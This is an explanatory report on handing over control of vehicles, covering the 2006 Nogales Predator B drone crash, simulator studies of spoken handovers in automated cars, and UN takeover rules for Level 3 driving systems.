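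In 2021, a new document replaced NATO's *Standard Interfaces of Unmanned Aircraft (UA) Control System (UCS)* (2017), the volume that defines these messages, so newer equipment may work differently. The third edition doesn't specify how skilled operators must be, although NATO acknowledges that such standards are also needed. Two stations can therefore be fully compatible even if the receiving pilot doesn't know how to fly the aircraft.

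### Nogales, 25 April 2006

US Customs and Border Protection patrolled the southern border with a Predator B, a turboprop drone with a 66-foot wingspan. Its ground station at an army airfield in Arizona had two nearly identical consoles. A pilot employed by the manufacturer, General Atomics, flew the aircraft from one, and a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other. If the pilot's console failed, the pilot could fly from the agent's.

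Both consoles had the same levers, but a lever's function depended on which console was flying the aircraft. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the agency, describes the condition lever's two functions.

| Lever position | At the console flying the aircraft | At the camera console |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Widens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve, which stops the engine | Locks the iris |
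| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the air | Narrows the iris |

At the camera console, the lever was normally in the middle.

*Aviation Accident Summary CHI06MA121* reproduces the NTSB's account of the flight. At 03:00 the accident pilot relieved a colleague at the first console, after a briefing he called normal. Soon afterwards a screen went blank, then came back with frozen data. He told the agent that he needed the second console, and the agent got up and left the ground station. The pilot checked the ignition and stability system settings on the second console. He also phoned his former instructor, who was in a building across the ramp.

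The checklist for a locked console called for pilots in both seats before the switch. Under the agency's procedures, an avionics technician could act as co-pilot and help with the checklist. A technician was in the ground station and twice advised the pilot to switch consoles, but did not act as co-pilot. The checklist also required the pilot to match the second console's controls to the first's, which meant pushing the condition lever forward. The pilot did not use the checklist or match the levers, and later said he had been in a "hurry".

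The pilot switched control with the lever still in the middle, so the second console commanded the fuel valve to close and the engine stopped. He saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The second console's main flight display was not showing engine data, because camera operators did not use that data. Another screen mixed engine warnings with less urgent ones, and every fault set off the same tone.

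The pilot thought the second console had locked up as well. Recorded data showed it was working, and the NTSB concluded he should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognised what was wrong. Instead, he and the technician cut the control link so that the aircraft would follow its lost-link programme, climbing to 15,000 feet and flying a set route until a station regained contact.

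Without engine power, the drone could not climb. It sank below the ground antenna's line of sight, and the crew could not reconnect. It crashed at about 03:50 within 100 yards of a house, injuring nobody.

### Knowing who has control, and being ready to use it

Everyone in the ground station knew who had control. The agent had left, the same pilot gave up control at one console and took it at the other, and the equipment transferred control to the console he had chosen. A perfect spoken exchange would not have moved the lever. The earlier change of pilots, at 03:00, caused no trouble and involved two people but only one set of levers.

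A receiver's confirmation therefore has to cover readiness as well as identity. To fly the aircraft safely, the receiver needs correctly set controls, a display of what the aircraft is doing, and the skill to respond. The Nogales pilot was short of all three. He had 519 hours on the older Predator A, which has no condition lever, but only 27 on the Predator B. According to Aviation Accident Summaries, he had not completed the training units on ground and air handovers, and his records listed no specific training in switching consoles. The agency had approved him to fly only with an instructor in the ground station.

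When the instructor arrived, he looked at the controls and said they were in the wrong positions. By then the aircraft was out of reach. His observation suggests that a second pilot following the checklist would have caught the mistake, although the instructor had the advantage of knowing something had gone wrong.

The Nogales case is also hard to place in ICAO's categories because it had features of two of them. A pilot moving to a standby station after a malfunction is making a handover, but a swap between two seats in one station resembles an exchange in a cockpit. The cockpit comparison works only if the levers at both seats do the same thing and stay in matching positions. On the Predator B they did not, so even a switch between consoles in the same room needed the full check.

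The second console's reliability was uncertain too. Before take-off, the technician could not connect the first console to the aircraft. The ground station had almost no spare parts, so he swapped the two consoles' main processor cards. The swap restored the connection, but the NTSB warned that such a repair may move an unresolved fault to the backup. The consoles had locked up nine times in three months, twice on the day of the accident, and the crews had come to treat the lockups as routine.

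### Taking the check out of the pilot's hands

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor. It listed the unresolved lockups, inadequate maintenance by the manufacturer and weak supervision by the border agency as contributing factors. This was the NTSB's first investigation of a drone accident, and it led to 22 recommendations, 17 of them to the border agency.

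In one of these, the NTSB asked the agency to have General Atomics change the system so that a crew could not shut down the engine by accident. In another, it asked for clear warnings of engine failures and console lockups, ranked by urgency. It also wanted the agency to find the cause of the lockups, train pilots better for emergencies, and keep a backup pilot or someone equally able to help readily available.

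In July 2004, almost two years before the crash, a Coast Guard crew cut off the fuel in the same way while switching operating positions on an Altair, a drone very similar to the Predator B, but managed to restart the engine. These two cases show that skipping a step could cause an engine failure with this design. We can't calculate an error rate from them, because the NTSB counted lockups but not the console switches that crews completed safely.

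After the Nogales crash, someone proposed an interlock that would block a transfer if the levers on the two consoles were in different positions. The NTSB could not evaluate the proposal because the agency and the manufacturer had not released the details. Control Chief's locomotive system has a similar safeguard, which checks the receiving worker's switches.

Comparing the two consoles can be unreliable in an emergency, because the pilot is usually switching away from a failed console, which may not report its lever positions correctly. If the interlock then blocked the transfer, nobody could fly the aircraft. Designers could instead compare the second console's lever with the actual position of the aircraft's fuel valve, or let the pilot override the block after a specific warning about the fuel.

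### What distance takes away

In a training aircraft, each pilot can look to check whether the other is holding the controls, as the FAA recommends. Remote pilots at different sites have to rely on what they tell each other or what their displays show. ICAO's briefing supplies much of the missing information, but its minimum list omits the lever positions at the receiving station. At Nogales, the pilot was close enough to see the levers, and the checklist required him to match them, but he skipped it.

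Remote pilots also cannot feel the aircraft move. Pilots on board would normally hear and feel an engine stop, but the Nogales pilot had to work it out from a falling altitude and warnings that were hard to tell apart. A receiving pilot likewise cannot feel a stick shake or a change in the controls as control passes. ICAO wants designers to consider replacing lost cues such as engine noise, vibration and acceleration, for example with sound alerts or a vibrating control.

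If the intercom fails, two pilots in a cockpit can usually still talk or use gestures, but two pilots at different sites need a second channel. ICAO prefers a voice link that does not run through the aircraft, which makes the pilots less likely to lose contact with the aircraft and each other at the same time. If the voice link fails before the receiving pilot has accepted control, it is safer for the giving pilot to keep flying and postpone the handover.

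If neither station can control the aircraft, the lost-link programme takes over. This prevents the worst effects of unattended control only if the aircraft can still fly. At Nogales, the transfer had stopped the engine, and the battery-saving system then switched off the satellite link that the automatic ignition needed. The NTSB therefore recommended a way to restart the engine during a lost-link flight without line-of-sight control, either automatically or through a backup satellite link.

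## Spoken handovers tested in driving simulators

Most of the evidence on drones, locomotives and ships comes from accident reports, manuals and patents, but researchers working on automated cars have also run experiments on spoken handovers, usually in simulators. They study Level 3 and Level 4 cars, whose drivers may have been reading or looking at a phone before they take the wheel again. These drivers have to find out both what the traffic is doing and who is driving, and most of the experiments focus on the traffic.

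### Two drivers and two steering wheels

Clark, Stanton and Revell, in *Conditionally and highly automated vehicle handover* (2019), used two people to imitate a handover between a car and its driver. Forty licensed drivers aged 18 to 61 were each paired with a stranger. The pairs sat side by side in a Land Rover simulator at the University of Southampton with two steering wheels, two displays and two sets of pedals. One person drove along a simulated motorway, playing the part of the automation, while the other read. *Identifying interaction types and functionality for automated vehicle virtual assistants* (Clark, Large and colleagues, 2023), a later analysis of the same experiment, reports that a curtain hung between them so that they could communicate only by speech.

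About once a minute, the experimenter tapped the person driving on the shoulder. That driver then told the other driver it was time to hand over. The incoming driver pressed a button on their own steering wheel, which gave them control instantly.

Each pair completed six rounds of six handovers. In the first and last rounds they could say whatever they liked. In the other four they followed a script, and the order of the scripts varied between pairs:

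- **Checklist with read-back:** the outgoing driver read out a checklist and the incoming driver repeated the information.
- **Checklist with questions:** the outgoing driver asked about the items on the checklist, such as what was in the left lane, and the incoming driver had to look and answer.
- **Open questioning:** the incoming driver asked whatever they wanted to know.
- **Countdown:** the incoming driver got 60 seconds' warning and no information about the road, as in a design that Volvo had presented.

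The outgoing driver said "I am ready to handover" and waited for an acknowledgement before using either the checklist or open questioning. The checklist began with a request to put hands on the wheel and a foot on the accelerator. It then covered hazards, lane, fuel, speed, the distance to the exit, and what the incoming driver had to do next.

### What drivers said when they could choose

In the first free-form round, 85% of handovers were what Clark and colleagues call a simple exchange. The outgoing driver gave notice, the incoming driver confirmed, and neither said anything about the road. Pilots learn much the same routine as the first two steps of their exchange, but these drivers used it without instruction. They had good reason to speak, because the curtain kept them from seeing what the other was doing.

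By the last round, simple exchanges had fallen to 30% of handovers. Drivers passed on an average of 1.6 kinds of information per handover, up from 0.39, and often talked about speed, lane position and nearby vehicles. They combined two or more methods in 25% of handovers, up from 4% at the start. Open questions appeared most often in these combinations. Some outgoing drivers gave all their information at once without asking for a response, which none of the scripts had taught them. Nobody used read-back in either free-form round.

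The fall in simple exchanges from 85% to 30% means that drivers had begun to say more about the road, not that they had stopped confirming. A simple exchange contains no information about the road, so a pair who mentioned the speed and then confirmed as before no longer counted as making one.

It is also unclear why participants said more. By the last round they had practised 24 scripted handovers, and no comparison group had practised without scripts. They may have found the scripts useful, become more comfortable talking to a stranger, or guessed what the researchers wanted to hear. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that learning may explain part of the change.

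### Workload, usability and steering

Participants filled in questionnaires on workload, usability and acceptance after each round. Both checklist methods scored significantly worse than both open questioning and the countdown on workload and usability, after correction for multiple tests. The acceptance results were less consistent. Drivers found both checklist methods less satisfying than open questioning, but only read-back was significantly less satisfying than the countdown. On usefulness, the only significant difference was between read-back and open questioning.

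Clark and colleagues found no significant difference between open questioning and the countdown on any questionnaire, although they conclude that drivers rated open questioning the most usable, best accepted and least demanding method. The ratings show that drivers disliked reciting a checklist or answering questions about it, but not that they would rather ask questions than just get a warning.

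The researchers also measured how people drove in the first five seconds after taking control. Speed dipped and recovered in the same way after all four methods. Sideways movement was greater after the checklist with questions than after read-back or open questioning, but did not differ significantly between the checklist and the countdown.

Clark and colleagues suggest that drivers who had to answer questions were busy searching the road. This is plausible, but it does not show that the questions made driving less safe. A driver who has just noticed a car in the next lane may move sideways to give it room, and the results include no count of collisions or of cars leaving their lane. In any case, steering in those five seconds shows how well people drove after they had pressed the button, when they already knew that they were driving.

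### What participants thought was safe

At the end, participants wrote down what they thought of the four scripts. Clark and colleagues sorted the comments by theme.

| Comment | Read-back | Checklist questions | Open questioning | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps safety | 9 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Efficient | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Suits the individual driver | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Inefficient | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
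| Frustrating | 9 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Unnecessary | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Stressful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The countdown scored well on the questionnaires, but it was the only method anyone described as unsafe. One participant found it easy but felt pressured to take over quickly and did not always check everything. Another liked being left to assess the situation alone.

Read-back drew as many comments about safety as about frustration. One participant called it "annoying and time consuming", while another valued it for making the driver aware of the situation. Most complaints about both checklist methods were about having to prove that the information had got through, and few were about the information itself.

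These comments are opinions about safety and could be wrong in either direction. For example, a driver who has recited a checklist may feel better prepared than they are.

### The same order of preference with a car's interface

Politis, Langdon and colleagues tested similar methods for returning control from an automated car to the driver (*An evaluation of inclusive dialogue-based interfaces for the takeover of control*, 2018). Participants of a wide range of ages tried four versions of the interface in a simulator. They accepted a simple countdown most readily, followed by an interface that asked them questions about the drive. One that made them repeat information came last, even when the researchers added visual and tactile cues.

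This supports the Southampton result in a more realistic setting, because the driver dealt with a machine instead of a stranger behind a curtain. The two studies are not fully independent, since Stanton and Revell worked on both and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover was involved in both.

Neither study shows that drivers would object to the kind of read-back pilots use. A student pilot repeats one short sentence about who has the controls. In Clark's read-back round, a pair went through six items of information at each of six handovers, all in about ten minutes, and almost everything they repeated was about the car and the road. In the first free-form round, the same people mostly confirmed the handover briefly without being asked, which suggests that a single "I have control" would bother them much less.

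### How long the conversations took

Clark, Large and colleagues returned to the recordings of the last free-form round and classified each phrase by its function, such as asking a question, giving advice or acknowledging. They reported 240 handovers, but this seems to count each one twice, once for each driver, since twenty pairs making six handovers each gives 120.

Half of the handovers took 13.5 seconds or less from the first word to the press of the button. A quarter took more than 22 seconds, and the longest took 72. In an earlier experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers who took over in their own time without a conversation needed about 2 to 26 seconds, with a median of 4.6. The two set-ups differ, but talking probably accounts for some of the extra time. A Level 3 car may not be able to wait a minute for the driver to finish asking questions.

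The typical handover had four turns of speech. The incoming driver usually spoke last, either to acknowledge the other driver or to say they were ready. Most pairs therefore left out the pilots' third sentence. At least one handover had only a single turn, so the incoming driver pressed the button without replying.

The missing third sentence mattered less in this simulator than it would in an aircraft, because an incoming driver who had pressed the button had good reason to think they were in control. The outgoing driver needed information more, because the curtain hid the button. On hearing "I'm ready", the outgoing driver knew that the other person was about to press it, but not whether they had.

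The researchers also sorted the drivers into types by how they talked. The most common type of outgoing driver was the "Information Desk" (39% of handovers), who described the road and answered questions. These handovers took a median of 19 seconds. The "Supervisor" (33%) gave advice and told the other driver when to take control. Among incoming drivers, the "Coordinator" (35%) mainly gave acknowledgements and reported being ready, while the "Silent Receiver" (14%) said little except that they were ready.

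Clark, Large and colleagues worry that Silent Receivers may be complacent, because they learn little about the road before taking over. But a short statement at the right moment may be enough to settle who is driving. Even a long, friendly conversation about lorries and exits can leave it unclear when control passes. The Supervisor's instruction to take control makes this clearer, and the researchers recommend it as a definite end to the conversation.

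### A voice assistant called Steeri

The Southampton researchers then designed a voice assistant for cars. As part of this work, Clark, Stanton and Revell (2020), in *Vocal guidance of visual gaze during an automated vehicle handover task*, examined how speech can direct a driver's eyes. In the doctoral thesis that brings the work together, *Designing Interactions in Automated Vehicles*, Clark (2020) reports that drivers relied more on displays close to their view of the road and argues for using speech to point them towards what matters.

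Clark then asked five human factors experts to spend a day proposing ideas for such an assistant. One suggested a sequence borrowed from aviation: "have control", "take control", "control accepted", "OK". Another idea was an interlock to prevent the car from handing over control until the driver was in the correct position. The group also invented a character called Steeri, who would appear on the windscreen and wear a captain's hat while in control.

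The prototype showed who was in control with a bar on the windscreen display and a coloured light. In its most talkative version, a planned handover went like this:

1. Steeri tells the driver that they will have to take control soon.
2. Steeri invites questions and answers them.
3. The driver says "I am ready to take control."
4. Steeri asks the driver to take control.
5. The driver presses a button on the end of the right-hand stalk.
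6. Steeri confirms that the driver is now in control.

This resembles the Air Force instructor's method of invitation, readiness and order. Pressing the button is a physical sign of acceptance, like shaking the stick. If a driver starts asking questions and then falls silent, the automation keeps driving.

In emergency handovers, the assistant told the driver to put down their book or phone and watch the road. The automation stopped driving between one and ten seconds later, without the driver having to press anything. Control Chief's locomotives also let one operator give up control before the other has accepted it, but the crew has to stop the train first, whereas these drivers were on a simulated motorway.

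### What the test of Steeri measured

Clark tested three interfaces with 46 drivers aged 22 to 75. The baseline imitated Cadillac's commercial system, Super Cruise, using a coloured light, beeps and short prompts such as "supervise". The second interface added Steeri's full sentences and windscreen display, and the third also let drivers ask questions. A researcher in the control room listened to the questions and chose or typed Steeri's answers. With each interface, the driver took over four times, twice in planned handovers and twice in emergencies.

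Of the 46 drivers, 38 ranked the baseline last and 29 preferred the version that answered questions. Drivers rated both versions of Steeri better than the baseline for acceptance, trust, workload and communication, but not for usability. With Steeri, they also moved the steering wheel slightly less after taking over, which Clark interprets as better control. Letting drivers ask questions improved only their rating of the communication. Some said they liked asking questions partly because it relieved the boredom.

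Clark considers the driver's statement of readiness essential for coordinating the handover. The experiment cannot show whether it is, because the statement came at the end of the questions and drivers did not try the same interface with and without it. Steeri also differed from the baseline in several ways, including the face, the display and the wording, and any of these could explain the better ratings.

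Because a person did the listening, the assistant was more reliable than a real one might be. Clark notes that there were no passengers or music, and that a car on the road may need another way to take questions. A car that mistook a passenger's "ready" for the driver's could hand control to someone who was still reading. Requiring the button press as well protects against this.

The experiment also assumed that the driver and the car were working together. Clark notes that drivers who do not understand the automation may fight it for control, which would be a form of dual input between a person and a machine. The results cover steering, speed and opinions, but not how often a driver thought the car was still driving when it was not.

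### Assistants that keep drivers talking

Some of the latest work uses language models, which can answer unscripted questions. In *Small Talk, Big Impact?*, Cockram, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested a language-model assistant on a test track with 40 people in a Level 3 scenario. The assistant checked in with drivers and drew their attention to their surroundings, because people with nothing to do in an automated car can become tired and slow to respond. The researchers identified three groups of users with different preferences and argue that assistants should adapt to them.

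In *ChatGPT on the Road* (2025), drivers kept a steadier speed and course with an assistant built on ChatGPT than in two comparison conditions. The assistant stayed silent until the driver said "Hey, CARA", so drivers could wait for an easier moment to ask a question. One driver asked whether they could overtake the vehicle ahead.

Both studies concern the conversation around the driving, and we can't tell from either whether an assistant can prevent doubt about who is in control. Free conversation could even create doubt. In a car that can drive itself, "Can I overtake?" might be a request for advice or a sign that the driver is about to take the wheel. Air Force pilots must say "aircraft", never "it", for a similar reason. An assistant could chat freely about the traffic and still use fixed wording whenever control is about to change.

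Repeating things aloud may have a benefit that the acceptance ratings don't measure. ETSC's *New study shows in-car voice assistants could help prevent drowsy driving crashes* (2025) describes an experiment in which British and Chinese researchers compared five ways of using a voice assistant on simulated late-night drives. Drivers who repeated phrases or answered questions stayed the most alert, felt less sleepy and kept to their lane better.

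Politis's participants liked these two methods least, but the effort that annoys drivers may also keep them awake. The late-night study shows that an unpopular method can still be useful, though it cannot show that read-back makes handovers safer because it did not involve any.

### The conflict between acceptance and verification

Ideally, a car would verify that the driver is ready before handing over control. The four methods in the 2019 experiment differ in how much they reveal about this. Read-back shows that the driver heard the information, and answering a question about the left lane shows that the driver has probably looked there. When the driver asks the questions, they show only what the driver thought to ask. A countdown shows nothing until the driver presses the button. Drivers found read-back and answering questions, the two methods that verify the most, the most demanding and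 least usable.

Drivers may switch off a spoken handover feature that irritates them, or answer it without thinking, so designers cannot ignore irritation. Airlines had the same problem when they tried to make both pilots speak at every mode change.

A spoken handover cannot simply follow drivers' preferences. Clark and colleagues note that open questioning leaves out essential information if the driver does not ask for it. Clark adds that what a driver most wants to know may not be what matters most for safety, and suggests that the car should give critical information by default and answer questions about the rest. The driver could acknowledge the critical information once, at the end, instead of item by item. Some pairs in the last free-form round already passed on their information in a single block.

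The ratings may also exaggerate the annoyance. Participants handed over about once a minute in each ten-minute round, so the road had probably changed little between checklists. On a real journey, a driver might take over only once or twice, after a long period of reading, and have more reason to listen to the checklist. Clark, Large and colleagues argue that less frequent handovers would not change how people talk. They may be right about the words people use, but people's patience seems more likely to change.

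The conflict is greatest when the car has to check that the driver understands the traffic. Confirming who is driving takes only a few words and a button press. Designers can also use unspoken signals, such as a light or a vibration in the seat. UN rules on takeover requests set separate conditions.

### An experiment on who is driving

The 2019 experiment did not test whether speech prevents doubt about who is driving. The incoming driver took control by pressing a button, so they knew when it happened. Both drivers also expected a transfer, because the outgoing driver had just felt a tap on the shoulder and the incoming driver had just heard the announcement. Nor did the experiment isolate the effect of an acknowledgement. Three of the four scripts included one before the information began, and the fourth, the countdown, left out both the acknowledgement and the information, so any difference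 could be due to either.

The drivers could still be mistaken about who had control. An outgoing driver who heard "OK, I'm ready" might have let go before the incoming driver pressed the button, briefly leaving the car without a driver. Or the incoming driver might have pressed it early, while the outgoing driver kept turning a wheel that no longer had any effect. The researchers did not report how often either happened.

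The same simulator could answer the question with a different design. Pairs would use one of four procedures, assigned at random:

- The outgoing driver announces the handover, and the incoming driver presses the button without speaking.
- The incoming driver also says "I have control."
- The outgoing driver then replies "You have control."
- Nobody has to reply, but a light in front of each driver shows which steering wheel is active.

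Handovers would come at irregular intervals, while the incoming driver was busy with an absorbing task. A small, randomly chosen share of handovers would include a fault, such as a burst of noise over one of the sentences or a button press that didn't register.

The main outcome would be the share of handovers after which at least one of the two drivers was wrong about who had control. A few seconds after some of the handovers, the experimenter would blank the screens, have each driver indicate privately who was driving, and check the answers against the simulator's record. The experimenter should use these interruptions sparingly because they would remind people to keep track of control. For the remaining handovers, sensors on the steering wheels could time how long nobody had their hands on the active wheel and how long someone tried to steer with the inactive one.

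The planted faults matter because speech should help with some and not others. If noise covers the announcement, the outgoing driver hears no reply and knows to keep driving. If the button fails, a spoken reply could make things worse, because the incoming driver may press it and say "I have control" without checking, and the outgoing driver then lets go. The captain at Douala made this kind of mistake when he said "OK, command". A light would show that the button had failed, but only to a driver who looked at it.

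Including faults also keeps the experiment to a practical size. Suppose that in ordinary handovers one of the drivers is wrong 5% of the time without a reply and 1% with one. By the usual formula, detecting that difference reliably would take about 280 handovers per procedure, and more in practice, because handovers by the same pair tend to be similar. Clark and colleagues had 120 for each script. If a fault misled drivers 30% of the time without a reply and 10% with one, the formula would require only about 60 faults per procedure, though again more would be needed in practice.

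To study real automation, the experimenter would replace the outgoing driver with software, and would then need to check only what the person in the driver's seat believes. The most interesting comparison would be between a car that confirms "You have control" after the button press and one that gives no confirmation.

The existing recordings might provide a first estimate without new participants. Clark, Large and colleagues report that a webcam behind each driver filmed their use of the steering wheel, and that the simulator recorded each transfer of control. If the recordings still exist, researchers could compare when the outgoing driver let go with when the other pressed the button. Whenever the outgoing driver let go first, nobody was steering in between.

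## Level 3 cars: what must happen before the driver has control

In the Southampton simulator, a driver pressed a button and had control instantly. A Level 3 car on a public road needs a more cautious procedure. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out the minimum steps for cars that keep their own lane on motorways.

The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without further input from the driver. They may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The original rules, which took effect in January 2021, limited the systems to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation. In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes these systems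 as among the first on the market that let a driver safely hand over control.

### Switching the automation on

The driver starts the automation with a dedicated control. Under paragraph 6.2.3, the automation may become active only if the driver is belted into the seat and available to take over, the road and conditions are suitable, the system's self-check has found no relevant failure, and its data recorder is working.

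If the automation is unavailable, the car must show this on a display. If it starts, the car must show a dedicated symbol, such as a steering wheel with the letter "A", and a second signal that the driver can easily notice while looking at the road. The driver therefore gets feedback either way, which the captain at Douala did not.

While the automation drives, the car must keep checking that the driver could take over. It needs at least two separate signs of this from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. Without them, it must warn the driver at once and issue a takeover request within another 15 seconds. If a manufacturer used both limits in full, a driver who fell asleep could go 45 seconds before the request. The car must also issue a takeover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

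### From the request to the takeover

UN rules call a takeover request a "transition demand". For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must make the request early enough to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, it must make the request as soon as it detects the problem.

| Time after the request starts | What the car must do | Paragraph |
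|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Give a visual signal, plus a sound, a vibration or both | 6.4.1 |
| Immediately | Stop showing films, games and the like on its own displays | 6.1.4 |
| Until the driver takes over or the fallback begins | Keep driving, and show a picture of hands and a steering wheel | 5.4.3, 6.4.3.1 |
| Within 4 seconds | Escalate the warning and include one the driver can feel, unless the car is stationary | 5.4.3.2, 6.4.1 |
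| When the driver takes over | Switch the automation off and signal that it is off | 6.2.4, 6.2.5, 6.4.2.3 |
| After at least 10 seconds without a takeover | Begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which brings the car to a stop | 5.4.4.1, 5.5.1 |

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 145 metres in the first four seconds and 360 metres in the first ten. It should then normally brake no harder than 4 m/s², and stopping at that rate would take another nine seconds and 160 metres. If the car does not slow down earlier, the shortest ordinary sequence therefore lasts about 19 seconds and covers more than half a kilometre.

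A typical driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment would have taken over soon after the warning escalated, but a car using the shortest limits would have stopped before the slowest drivers took over. These drivers were under no time pressure, so the comparison probably overstates how many drivers would miss a real deadline.

The car must wait at least ten seconds before the fallback, and the paragraph sets no maximum. A manufacturer can give drivers longer when the road ahead allows it. The extra time could allow a spoken exchange like those researchers have tested in simulators.

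### What counts as taking over

During a takeover request, the driver can take control in several ways. One is to press the switch that turns the automation off. The switch must have some protection against accidental use, such as a double press or a minimum hold time. The car must also ensure that the driver is steering at that moment, for instance by having the switch on the steering wheel.

The driver can also override the automation by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. The steering input must exceed a threshold of force and duration, which varies with how attentive the driver appears to be. Like the Navy's rule about bumped sticks, this threshold is meant to keep an accidental input from being treated as a takeover. The regulation gives no figures and leaves manufacturers to justify their own.

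The driver can also take control by holding the wheel in response to the request, but the car must confirm that the driver is attentive. It does this by detecting a gaze directed mainly at the road ahead, a look at the mirrors, or a head movement directed mainly towards driving. This method works only during a takeover request or the fallback, so at other times a driver can rest both hands on the wheel without switching the system off.

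If the driver brakes harder than the automation but isn't holding the wheel, the driver's braking takes priority, but the automation keeps steering and the car issues a takeover request. Pressing the accelerator firmly or using the indicator also triggers a request. Keeping the automation steering is sensible because a startled driver might stamp on the brake with a laptop in both hands, and if that switched the automation off, nobody would be steering.

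Under the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system "at any time", but later paragraphs allow exceptions. The car may weaken or ignore an input that would cause an imminent collision, and may delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre. A driver could therefore try to take control and briefly not get it. The car must record that it suppressed the input, but the required driver notifications do not include a separate signal for this.

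The regulation also deals with part of the problem that caused the crash at Nogales, where the receiving console was not ready to fly the drone. During automated driving, the car has to operate the wipers, lights and demister as needed, so that the driver can resume control at any time without first having to switch them on.

### The signal that the automation is off

Once the driver has taken over, the car must show that the automation is off. Paragraph 6.4.2.3 allows it to do this by turning off the symbol for automated driving. The car must also make a sound, unless the driver took over after a request that already included one.

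The takeover request can be seen as the offer of control, and the driver's action as the acknowledgement. The confirmation may be only a symbol disappearing, which is weaker than an instructor saying "You have the flight controls." The procedure still meets the definition of positive exchange of control, because the automation keeps driving until the driver has responded.

A driver who knows the rules could also tell that the automation is off because the warnings have stopped. The takeover request is allowed to end only when the automation switches off or the fallback begins, and the fallback has its own warnings. However, a new driver may not know this, and drivers watching traffic can easily miss that a warning has disappeared from the dashboard.

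If the automation switches off without first requesting a takeover, the car must make a sound as well as remove the symbol. This is the case where a driver is least likely to expect the change. For example, a driver might nudge the wheel to avoid a piece of tyre and assume that the car will then carry on by itself, but a firm enough nudge turns the automation off.

The car must also not switch from automated driving to a lesser form of assistance that keeps steering or controlling speed (paragraph 6.2.6). This makes the driver's task easier to understand, because there is no intermediate mode in which the car still holds its lane but the driver has to supervise. Emergency braking and similar systems stay on, and the car may gradually reduce its steering support while the driver gets used to steering again.

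The regulation offers less protection against a driver who takes over and then lets go. The automation cannot restart without a deliberate action by the driver, so if the driver returns to a phone believing that the car is still driving itself, nobody is controlling the car. The emergency systems will not drive it, though they may help once a collision is imminent.

### If the driver does not respond

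When the fallback begins, the car switches on its hazard lights and its warnings become more urgent. For example, the picture of the steering wheel might flash red. The driver can still take over until the car stops. If the car has a severe failure, it may begin the fallback immediately instead of waiting ten seconds.

The car should stop where the risk is lowest, such as on a hard shoulder. If it cannot change lanes automatically, it stops in its current lane. The automation then switches off, and the car must not move again without manual input. The driver has to restart the engine before using the automation again.

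Nobody is driving at the end of this sequence, but the car is stationary, which is safer than moving at speed with nobody in control. A stopped car is still in danger on a motorway, especially in a traffic lane, so the fallback is a poor substitute for a driver who responds.

The data recorder must store each takeover request and its cause, how the driver switched the automation off, and the start of any fallback. Its time stamps must be accurate to within a second. Investigators could use these records to measure how long drivers take to respond and how often they fail to. The recorder does not have to log the driver letting go of the wheel just after taking over, which would be one of the best signs that the driver thought the car was still in control.

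### What the 2026 global rules add

The UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls them the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. The rules also cover Level 3, according to a law firm's overview, Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the two versions as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Countries that apply Regulation 185 are bound by it and recognise each other's approvals. The technical regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China.

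Each country in that wider group decides what to adopt. In January 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked for public comments on the draft in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). It listed the safety of interactions between the user and the automation among the draft's main subjects.

The new rules depend less on fixed limits. In a meeting report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative said that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on strict pass/fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

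This flexibility lets a manufacturer with good evidence choose a better warning time than four seconds. But if each manufacturer designs its own sequence for transferring control, drivers may have to learn a new one with every car.

AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an article by a vehicle security company, says that a system which relies on a human fallback must verify that the person is ready before it transfers control. If this reading is right, the requirement is broader than Regulation 157's, which requires an attention check when the driver only takes hold of the wheel but not when the driver uses the off control. A late amendment to the draft, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), refers to gaze directed at the area relevant to driving, so where the driver looks probably still matters.

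Inside Global Tech also cites disabling the manual controls during automated driving as an example of a safeguard against misuse. In a Level 3 car, that could stop a driver from claiming control by turning the wheel. The safeguard makes more sense in a vehicle that never needs a driver. The overview is also unreliable on this point, because it mistakenly classes Regulation 157 as a driver-assistance rule.

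Regulation 157 still exists. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposed supplement under which it would no longer apply to lane keeping systems approved under the new regulation. Cars approved that way would not have to meet the 4-second and 10-second limits in Regulation 157. The new rules may change too, since the working group plans at least two rounds of amendments and expects to finish its drafts by January 2029.

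### Mediator's transfer ritual

A European research project called Mediator tried to give drivers one sequence to learn for every change of control. It ran from 2019 to 2023 and developed a system that judges whether the driver or the automation is fitter to drive. Van Grondelle, Van Egmond and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines safe HMI design*, describe the sequence, which they call a "transfer ritual". (HMI stands for human-machine interface, the lights, sounds and controls through which a driver and a car interact.)

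The ritual has the same order whether the driver is handing over or taking back control:

1. The car gives a first signal that a change is coming.
2. It waits, and checks whether the driver is fit to drive.
3. It gives a second, more urgent signal.
4. It waits and checks again.
5. It gives a third signal, which coincides with the action that transfers control.

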